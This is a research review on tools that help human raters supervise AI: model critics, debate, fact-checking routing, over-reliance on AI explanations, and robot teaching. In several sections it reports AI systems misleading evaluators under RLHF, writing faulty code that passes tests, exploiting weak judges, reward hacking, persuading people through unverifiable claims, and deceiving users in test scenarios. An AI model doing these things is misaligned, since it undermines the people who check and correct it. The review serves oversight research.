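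It is less clear why people did this, because the researchers didn't ask about motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Three further experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) support this account. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, in some cases including their own. They could have earned more by accepting low offers, because they would have received the money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they acted more on intuition than on calculation.

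Whether this makes the feedback better depends on what the developer wants the AI to learn. People who reject unfair offers are teaching it well if it should make fair offers, but their responses will mislead it if it should predict what people normally accept. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants in the 2023 study what the AI was meant to learn, so they had to decide for themselves. A developer could avoid some ambiguity by asking either "What would you accept?" or "What should the AI learn to offer?", although these experiments didn't compare such questions.

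The lasting effect also complicates Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' reply. If training changed only how people express their preferences, they should be able to go back to their usual way of answering once the instructions no longer apply. Treiman and colleagues' participants did not go back, which the researchers attribute to habit. A habit doesn't necessarily mean that people's values have changed, but a rater who keeps using one project's criterion in the next could still give misleading feedback.

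## Summaries and code: pointing out flaws and arguing both sides

DxHF showed raters where two replies differed, but raters still had to find the errors themselves. A model can instead write a critique that points out the errors, or two models can argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Researchers developed both methods for outputs that people struggle to check alone, such as a summary of a long text they haven't read or a program that uses an unfamiliar library.

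### A critic for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), a team at OpenAI, trained a language model to write summaries and criticise them. They did this in three rounds:

1. People wrote summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote new summaries, people wrote critiques of those, and the model learned to imitate the critiques.
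3. People judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict their judgements.

One story was about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

The researchers then asked raters to list as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful it predicted they would be, and could copy any of them into their own list and edit them.

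Raters with help listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help. But they edited only 15% of the critiques they copied, so they might have accepted bad ones. To check this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. These writers later judged the raters' lists of flaws.

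| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques helped raters find real flaws, and the share of listed flaws that were valid hardly changed. But raters listed more flaws, so by these figures the number of invalid ones per summary also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

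The model's critiques were less helpful than human-written ones. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the model could sometimes detect that a summary was poor without being able to describe what was wrong, so it may have detected a flaw that its critique doesn't mention.

### Planted bugs in code

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on quoted parts of a program. They used RLHF instead of imitation:

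1. A paid reviewer inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote and records what is wrong. She also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. She compares several critiques of the altered code. She rates whether each one finds the bug, whether it leaves out other serious problems, whether it includes invented or trivial ones, and how good it is overall.
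3. The researchers train a reward model on the overall ratings and use it to train the critic.

A planted bug gives reviewers something specific to look for. Reviewers agreed more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

McAleese and colleagues had reviewers from the same pool write critiques to compare with CriticGPT's. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. Some started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept or deleted these comments but less often added their own.

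CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made, raters preferred the model-written critique to the human one 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also flagged more problems that weren't real, and pairing it with a person reduced these false alarms.

| | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
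| Reviewer alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |
| Reviewer with CriticGPT | About as high as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed its critique to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had criticised. Reading the critique could also have led some people to give a lower rating than the answer deserved.

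McAleese and colleagues did not train a new chatbot on the improved feedback. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, which training might reinforce.

### How long a critique should be

A critic that lists more problems will catch more real ones but also report more that don't exist. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a set of programs contains 100 real flaws, and a developer can set the critic to write short or long critiques.

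| | Short critiques | Long critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws listed | 50 | 140 |
| Real flaws among them | 40 | 70 |
| Invented flaws among them | 10 | 70 |
| Share of real flaws found | 40% | 70% |
| Share of listed flaws that are real | 80% | 50% |

Switching to the long critiques gives the rater 30 more real flaws and 60 more invented ones to check. Whether this improves her feedback depends on how well she can tell them apart. If she recognises every real flaw and wrongly accepts one in ten of the invented ones, her feedback gains 30 correct complaints and 6 false ones. If she accepts half of the invented ones instead, it gains 30 of each. Even if she makes no mistakes, checking the 90 extra items takes three hours at two minutes each.

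CriticGPT has an adjustable setting for this. The software generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total:

*Total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages commented on*

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than CriticGPT alone at any setting. The researchers could not say which setting produces the best feedback for training, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training.

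Better critics can improve the balance between valid and invented flaws. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for systems that review scientific papers, found that one system listed an exceptionally large number of valid flaws and invented about 3.6% of the flaws it listed. Another invented about 16.2%. All the invented flaws were minor, so a rater short of time could reasonably start with the critical flaws. But the benchmark doesn't test whether reading the critiques helps people judge papers better.

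### Two debaters and a judge

A critique can be wrong, and the rater may not be able to tell. In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a person reads both sides and decides. Each model can strengthen its case by pointing out the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

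Suppose the judge has to decide whether a character in a story stole a ring. One debater quotes a scene in which she hides it from her sister, and the other quotes an earlier scene in which her aunt gives it to her. A judge who heard only the first debater would probably think she stole it.

Researchers compare debate with this one-sided situation, which they call consultancy. A model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and a judge can question the model. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. Ordinary chatbots are often right much more than half the time, so beating consultancy doesn't show that debate would beat one.

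Michael and colleagues used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The judges could not read the stories and saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments, and short quotations that the software had matched to the text. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 debated in separate sessions.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection and also hid the story from the judges. GPT-4 Turbo made all the arguments. The table shows how often human judges in the two studies chose the right answer.

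| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Debate helped when the debaters were skilled. The difference between 78% and 80% was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was bad at both debating and consulting, and it often repeated quotations. As a consultant, it lied so poorly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

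Judges also made different mistakes in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the wrong decisions after consultancy with a person, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong decisions after a debate between people, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. More skilled debaters should leave out important evidence less often, while more skilled consultants would probably hide it better.

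Khan and colleagues tested this by selecting the arguments that a model found most persuasive. AI judges made more correct decisions when debaters were more persuasive, and fewer when consultants were. But they caution that their debaters depended on verified quotations. Without those quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who couldn't see the text would have had no way to know.

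### Questions on which people already have a view

Two later studies used questions on which people already had opinions, unlike the earlier questions about obscure science-fiction stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after reading arguments from GPT-4o that cited sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

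Consultancy changed overall accuracy only slightly, but many individual judgements switched in each direction. When the consultant argued against a person's initial answer, 75% of wrong judgements switched to the right answer and 51% of right judgements switched to the wrong one. Because people were initially right more often than wrong, consultancy led to slightly more new errors than corrections. Among people with mainstream beliefs, 22.9% of judgements went from right to wrong after consultancy, compared with 8.6% after debate. Among sceptical people, the two methods did not differ significantly.

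The most recent of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements from 507 people across several experiments. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had three turns each of up to 100 words.

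Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. But the debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would still have raised its accuracy by almost 9 of the 16 points. Its final accuracy was about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

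The final accuracy was also far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported, possibly because the debaters had no hidden text to take verified quotations from. Without those quotations, judges had less to help them choose between two confident accounts.

Combining judgements helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Developers who use debate to collect labels may therefore get better results by having several people vote independently than by having them discuss the question.

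Weaker AI models benefited less reliably from debate when judging. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper models can't count on the same gains.

### Explanations that win approval

With all these methods, if training rewards a system for output that people approve of, the system can learn to convince people without being right.

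Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models that answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. After RLHF, the models' outputs were hardly more likely to be correct, but people working under time limits approved more of them and were more likely to accept wrong ones. Without being instructed to mislead anyone, the models had learned to choose or make up evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests their evaluators tended to run. The researchers used the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval when training models on the programming task, so the programming result depends partly on how well those tests represent a human evaluator.

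CriticGPT's training carries the same risk, because its reward model predicts people's ratings. If the critic invents a problem with an obscure library and no rater checks the claim, the false complaint can score as well as a true one.

Today's models are also better at convincing people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British political issues with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI changed their opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, including four world champions. This advantage seems to come from how much information the AI gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters were after coaching.

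The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People largely couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones, and their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

In these conversations, the AI was trying to change people's opinions and had no opponent, so they don't measure how often a rater would accept a false critique. But they add a reason to worry about long critiques. A rater may lower an answer's rating because the list of complaints is long, even if she would reject most of them one by one. The AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a rater submits her judgement straight away, so this decline wouldn't protect feedback.

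### Rewarding flaws that someone has verified

One reply is to reward a critic for flaws that someone has confirmed by other means. Planted bugs make this possible, because the reviewer knows what is wrong before she reads the critique. The reward also has to count invented flaws against the critic:

*Reward = real flaws found − penalty × invented flaws*

With the invented numbers above, short critiques score 40 − 10 × penalty and long ones score 70 − 70 × penalty. If the penalty is zero, long critiques score higher, so rewarding a critic only for finding planted bugs would teach it to list everything it can think of. The scores are equal at a penalty of 0.5, and above that short critiques score higher.

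Penalizing a critic for inventing flaws is harder than rewarding it for finding planted ones. A developer can sometimes expose an invented bug by running a test that should fail if the bug is real, but no such test can check a complaint that a summary leaves out something important. Planted flaws can also differ from the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues report that their planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, so a critic could become good at finding planted bugs and still miss natural ones.

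Another response is to limit what persuasion can achieve. Khan and colleagues capped each debate at 900 words and told judges to trust only verified quotations, so that a debater couldn't win by overwhelming them with claims. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments go further by showing some people evidence without a verdict, and also include a form of debate.

Debate can also protect against convincing falsehoods, because an opponent can expose one that the judge would have missed. It is not yet known whether this still works when training rewards the debaters for winning. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that used AI judges. In one, training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. In the other, debate training improved accuracy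 on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker model judging them.

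## Fact-checking: evidence compared with verdicts and reasoning

In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges could trust only the quotations that software had matched to the story. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of giving raters such quotations without any arguments based on them. The raters checked sentences from a chatbot's answers. Developers need this feedback to measure and reduce false statements.

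### Sending people only the uncertain cases

The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers used the majority answer as the reference label.

The fact-checking AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 remaining runs give the verdict "accurate", the final verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is 0.60.

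The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited through Prolific, working without help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote. Their ratings could still be useful to a developer, because when the AI's confidence was low, its accuracy fell further than theirs did. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%.

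A developer can therefore route each sentence by confidence, accepting the AI's verdict above a threshold and asking people at or below it. If the threshold is too low, people see few of the sentences they could help with. If it is too high, they replace verdicts that are more accurate than their own. The benefit depends on two things:

*Gain from routing = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)*

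With a threshold of 0.62, people received 14.6% of the sentences, so overall accuracy rose by 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. This gain was statistically significant. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

Routing can't correct errors that the AI makes confidently. Based on the percentages, the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people checked. The other 125 errors would remain however well the raters did.

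### Ten groups of raters

The next question was what to show people for the uncertain sentences. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the AI checks the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It quotes a page stating that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and a food database that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. A rater who sees only these quotations has to work out that 100 g covers a day's needs. The full display includes this comparison, along with a verdict ("accurate") and a confidence score (95%).

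The researchers divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. Six groups, listed in the six rows after "Evidence" in the table, saw combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

| Group | What raters saw |
|---|---|
| No help | The sentence and the chatbot's answer, with the option of searching the web themselves |
| Search results | The AI's search queries, with links and short extracts from the pages |
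| Evidence | Search results and the quotations the AI had selected |
| Reasoning | Evidence, a list of the claims and an explanation for each |
| Reasoning and confidence | The same, with the AI's confidence |
| Verdict | The AI's verdict on the whole sentence |
| Verdict and confidence | The same, with the AI's confidence |
| Reasoning and verdicts | Evidence, reasoning, and verdicts on each claim and the whole sentence |
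| Full display | The same, with the AI's confidence |
| Debate | Two sets of evidence, reasoning and verdicts, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not |

Software had checked that each quotation came word for word from a search result. Every group that received help read warnings that the AI could be wrong and that its evidence could be untrustworthy or irrelevant.

### Helpful when right, harmful when wrong

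Individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time on the 280 uncertain sentences. Showing them evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other display produced a statistically significant improvement. The table shows why evidence did better than the more detailed display of reasoning and verdicts.

| | AI right (169 sentences) | AI wrong (111 sentences) | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
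| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The evidence figures fit the formula for assisted accuracy: 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3. The same calculation for raters without help gives 67.4, which matches the reported 67.3 apart from rounding. A caption in the paper gives 69.3%, which doesn't fit. The 45% follows from the formula and the other two figures in that row.

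Reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them badly when it was wrong. The first effect raised overall accuracy by about 9 points, and the second lowered it by about 6.5. Of the 111 sentences the AI got wrong, raters would judge about 50 correctly with reasoning and verdicts, 68 without help and 71 with evidence.

The confidence score didn't prevent this over-reliance. It was never above 62% on these sentences, so raters could see that the verdict was doubtful. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a verdict with this score still did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only the verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, did not. The clearest harm therefore came from combining a verdict with supporting reasoning.

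Neither search results alone nor the debate made a significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them. The debate was twice as long as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

The case against showing reasoning with verdicts is stronger than the case for showing evidence. Reasoning with verdicts reduced people's accuracy when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). The overall accuracy gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023 and was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, so chance could have produced it. Accuracy with evidence also did not differ significantly from accuracy with any display that included reasoning, except the debate.

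The experiment also does not show that giving raters quotations is safe when the quotations are misleading. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right. In some cases where the verdict was wrong, the AI may have found good sources and misread them, so a rater who saw only the sources could still reach the right answer. A rater who saw only quotations from an outdated page would not have that advantage.

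### How practice changed the results

The researchers then repeated the evidence condition with enough raters to take majority votes. On the uncertain sentences, the majority was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the uncertain sentences went to raters without help.

Evidence may not account for all of those two extra points. The raters without help had taken part in the first wave of experiments, while the repeated evidence condition was open to anyone from the earlier waves, and some of its 264 participants had already practised the task.

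Practice seems to have mattered a great deal. In a later wave, individual raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, almost as high as the 75.1% that individual raters had scored in the repeated evidence condition. The table shows routing accuracy over all 1,918 sentences, using majority votes.

| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy |
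|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Repeated evidence condition | 91.3% |
| Later wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Later wave, evidence | 90.5% |
| Later wave, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Later wave, full display | 88.9% |

The later wave's majority votes are less accurate because it collected fewer ratings per sentence, so its rows are best compared with each other. Routing still beat the AI alone, but evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display significantly lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

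Practised raters probably already know how to find a good source, so the AI's quotations save them less work. They also lose more accuracy by deferring to the AI, whose verdicts on the uncertain sentences were right 60.5% of the time. A rater who would be right 74% of the time on her own loses more by adopting those verdicts than one who would be right 67% of the time.

Jain and colleagues compared averages from different waves and did not track how individual raters improved. Better raters may have been more likely to return, and some had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks. In either case, a display that helped when a project started may stop helping later. A developer could detect this by regularly giving some raters no help and comparing their accuracy with everyone else's.

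### Two candidate answers on harder questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on a wider range of tasks. The 1,886 questions came from nine datasets and included web searches, questions about long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. First, 420 people answered questions without seeing the model's suggestions. They could search the web and use other AI tools, but not rely on AI alone.

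Routing barely improved accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested it on 952 questions, after excluding a dataset on which the model was almost always right. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

Perfect routing would have done better, reaching 77.8%, because people were right and the model was wrong on 85 of the questions. But the model was often confident on those questions, and the software sent only nine of them to people. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, low confidence had been a fairly good sign of error.

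Some of the missed questions had features that might be a better basis for routing than confidence. In one deception dataset, people noticed when an assistant steered a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links. In the web search dataset, people did well on questions that needed one fact, and the model did well on questions that required linking several. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the questions afterwards and have not yet tested a routing method that uses them.

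They also tested whether seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, helped people do better on the questions where the model was least confident. Another 46 people used this display. The table shows how often individuals were right on the 122 test questions.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
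| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

About two-thirds of the overall gain came from questions that the model answered correctly. The smaller gain on the other questions could be due to chance. With suggestions, people did about as well as the model alone (37.7%), so the developer gained little by involving them. By majority vote, the suggestions raised accuracy only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

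Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, because people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the model was wrong. But they did no worse on those questions than people who saw no suggestions, whereas Jain and colleagues did measure such a drop. People without suggestions were right only 19.3% of the time on those questions, compared with 61.5% on the sentences that Jain and colleagues' AI got wrong, so there was much less accuracy to lose.

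Signs of harm were clearer on the web search questions, the task closest to checking facts. For eight of the 30 uncertain questions, neither suggestion was right, and the majority answered wrongly with the suggestions but correctly without them. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Offering a second option did not prevent this pattern, which resembles the anchoring that Ghai and colleagues looked for in their labelling experiment.

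### Questions that disappear when software divides them

A third condition, with 59 people, focused their time on the parts of each question that were difficult for the model. GPT-5-mini broke each question into subtasks, answered them all and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five, and could correct its other answers. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

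This suits questions made of independent facts. One question in the web search dataset is who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. A person can look up the year and then the election without keeping the whole problem in mind. On the 20 test questions from this dataset, majority accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, while the model alone scored 30%.

On the three deception datasets, every final answer was wrong. Participants were supposed to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, but the model split the topic of the conversation into subtasks instead. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get someone to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away, and none about the tutor's behaviour.

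In another case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and it was confident about all of them, so people weren't required to answer any. In a third dataset, the model did check the false claim that an assistant was promoting. But the subtasks it passed to people were about sources and alternative motives, not whether the assistant was being deceptive.

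This test had only 17 deception questions, but they had yes/no answers, so guessing would have got about half right. A score of zero suggests that the final answers no longer addressed the question. Better answers to the subtasks would not have helped, because the tutor could be trying to deceive someone even if each step in the gardening conversation was correct.

Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, such as checking whether its behaviour in one part of the conversation matches its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not tested either idea.

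The method also failed on graduate-level science, where majority accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on 12 questions that required people to consider several technical constraints together. Sometimes the model was confident in all its intermediate answers and still reached the wrong conclusion. Over all 122 questions, individual accuracy was 26.3% with subtasks, slightly lower than the 28.4% without suggestions.

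### Evidence within the same window

Jain and colleagues showed people in their evidence condition quotations. Many chatbots provide links instead, and in earlier studies few people clicked them. *Show me the evidence* tested how 208 people used evidence and explanations when they could open the source documents inside the fact-checking tool.

Each person evaluated an AI's verdicts on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI, a small model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct), judged this false with 31% certainty. One document explained that the claim distorted a quotation, which originally said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

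The researchers selected the claims so that half of the AI's verdicts were right and half were wrong, with high and low certainty among both. They randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- **Verdict explanation:** how the documents supported the AI's verdict.
- **Uncertainty explanation:** which agreements and conflicts in the documents made the AI more or less certain.
- **No explanation:** only the verdict and certainty score, repeated in a sentence.

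Everyone could open two documents per claim with a click. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People accepted the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones, but they still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not make people significantly better at rejecting its errors, and some participants found those explanations contradictory or confusing.

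Participants used the documents much more than people in earlier studies had used links, which only 10% to 28% had clicked. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported basing 67.8% of their decisions on the evidence, more than on any other source of information.

Explanations led people to open less of the evidence. Without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 57% of those given verdict explanations and 55% of those given uncertainty explanations. Opening fewer documents does not seem to have made people accept more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and drew attention to the relevant passages. Some participants said they found mistakes in the AI's logic by comparing an explanation with the document.

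The experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group could open it. The researchers also steered people towards evaluating the AI. In early trials, they asked whether each claim was true or false, and people read the documents and largely ignored the AI's output. They then asked instead whether people would use the AI's verdict. A rater who has to label a claim, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment, can't ask for more research.

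The researchers removed the sources' names so that participants' opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the results. Some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and some trusted documents more if they contained statistics. Even raters who always read the evidence may therefore accept poor evidence because it looks authoritative.

### Whether cheaper checking explains the results

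Two earlier papers found different effects of explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations could help people reject bad advice when the explanations made it easier to check. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

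Suppose a rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a verdict is wrong, and that catching an error would be worth ten minutes of her time. Checking is worth up to two minutes to her, so she accepts the verdict if finding a source would take five minutes, but checks it if the relevant quotation is on the screen and takes one minute to read.

Now suppose the AI adds a persuasive explanation, and she lowers her estimate of the chance of an error to 5%. Checking is then worth only 30 seconds of her time, so she accepts the verdict even though the quotation is still there to check. An explanation can therefore make checking faster but also make it seem less necessary.

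Several newer results fit the idea that the effort of checking matters. People opened documents inside the tool far more often than they had clicked links in earlier studies, though the tasks also differed. Xu and colleagues read through their results and found that suggestions helped when they gave people something easy to verify, such as a specific answer to look for in a long story. On tedious questions, people tended to use suggestions as a shortcut. Practice should also make evidence less useful, because experienced raters can check more easily without it.

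But lower effort alone can't explain the most important difference in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The display with reasoning and verdicts contained the same search results and quotations as the evidence display, so raters could have checked just as easily. It also included an answer they could adopt without checking, whereas raters who saw only evidence had to form their own judgement.

Evidence didn't make the work quicker either. Every display increased the time raters spent on each sentence, and those who saw evidence took much longer than those without help. This doesn't rule out the idea that evidence helps by making checking easier, because people may check more often when each check takes less effort. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have visited more of the linked pages, but they didn't measure how much checking people did.

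Jain and colleagues' test of bonuses fits the account less well. If people skip checks because the reward isn't worth the effort, paying them more for accuracy should reduce over-reliance, as it did for Vasconcelos and colleagues. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters without help, this raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than those without help. The target may have been too high to motivate everyone, since average accuracy on the uncertain sentences was below 80% in every group.

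The effort of checking therefore explains some of the newer results, particularly why people use evidence that is easy to reach. It doesn't fully explain why the same evidence no longer protected raters once they also saw a verdict and supporting reasoning. None of these studies independently varied both the effort needed to reach the quotations and whether raters saw a verdict, so they can't separate the two effects.

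## Teaching robots: saying what the robot is unsure about

People who teach a robot by demonstration produce the behaviour themselves, often by moving the robot's arm through the task, whereas fact-checkers judge sentences that already exist. The robot's software then infers a reward function from the demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) begins with a case in which this goes wrong.

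A woman shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She wants it to stay well away from a laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes the laptop at a different distance in each demonstration. Later, the robot keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

Suppose her three demonstrations had these measurements (the numbers are invented):

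| Demonstration | Average distance from the laptop | Average tilt of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 cm | 2° |
| Second | 45 cm | 3° |
| Third | 70 cm | 4° |

The tilt hardly changes, so she was probably controlling it. The cup's distance from the laptop changes a lot, either because she doesn't mind how close it gets or because she wasn't thinking about it. Most learning methods assume she doesn't mind.

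### Why the demonstrations can't settle it

Merker and colleagues model how likely a person is to demonstrate a particular path:

*Probability of a path ∝ exp(sum over all features of attention × preference weight × feature value)*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is e to the power x. A feature is something the software can measure, such as the distance from the laptop. The preference weight is how much the person values that feature, and attention is how reliably her demonstrations reflect it. Preference models for comparing clips use a similar exponential formula, but without a separate attention value for each feature.

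Suppose she chooses between two paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop, 0.2 metres for one and 0.7 metres for the other. If her attention is 1 and her preference weight is 4, she is e^(1 × 4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, times as likely to take the farther path as the nearer one.

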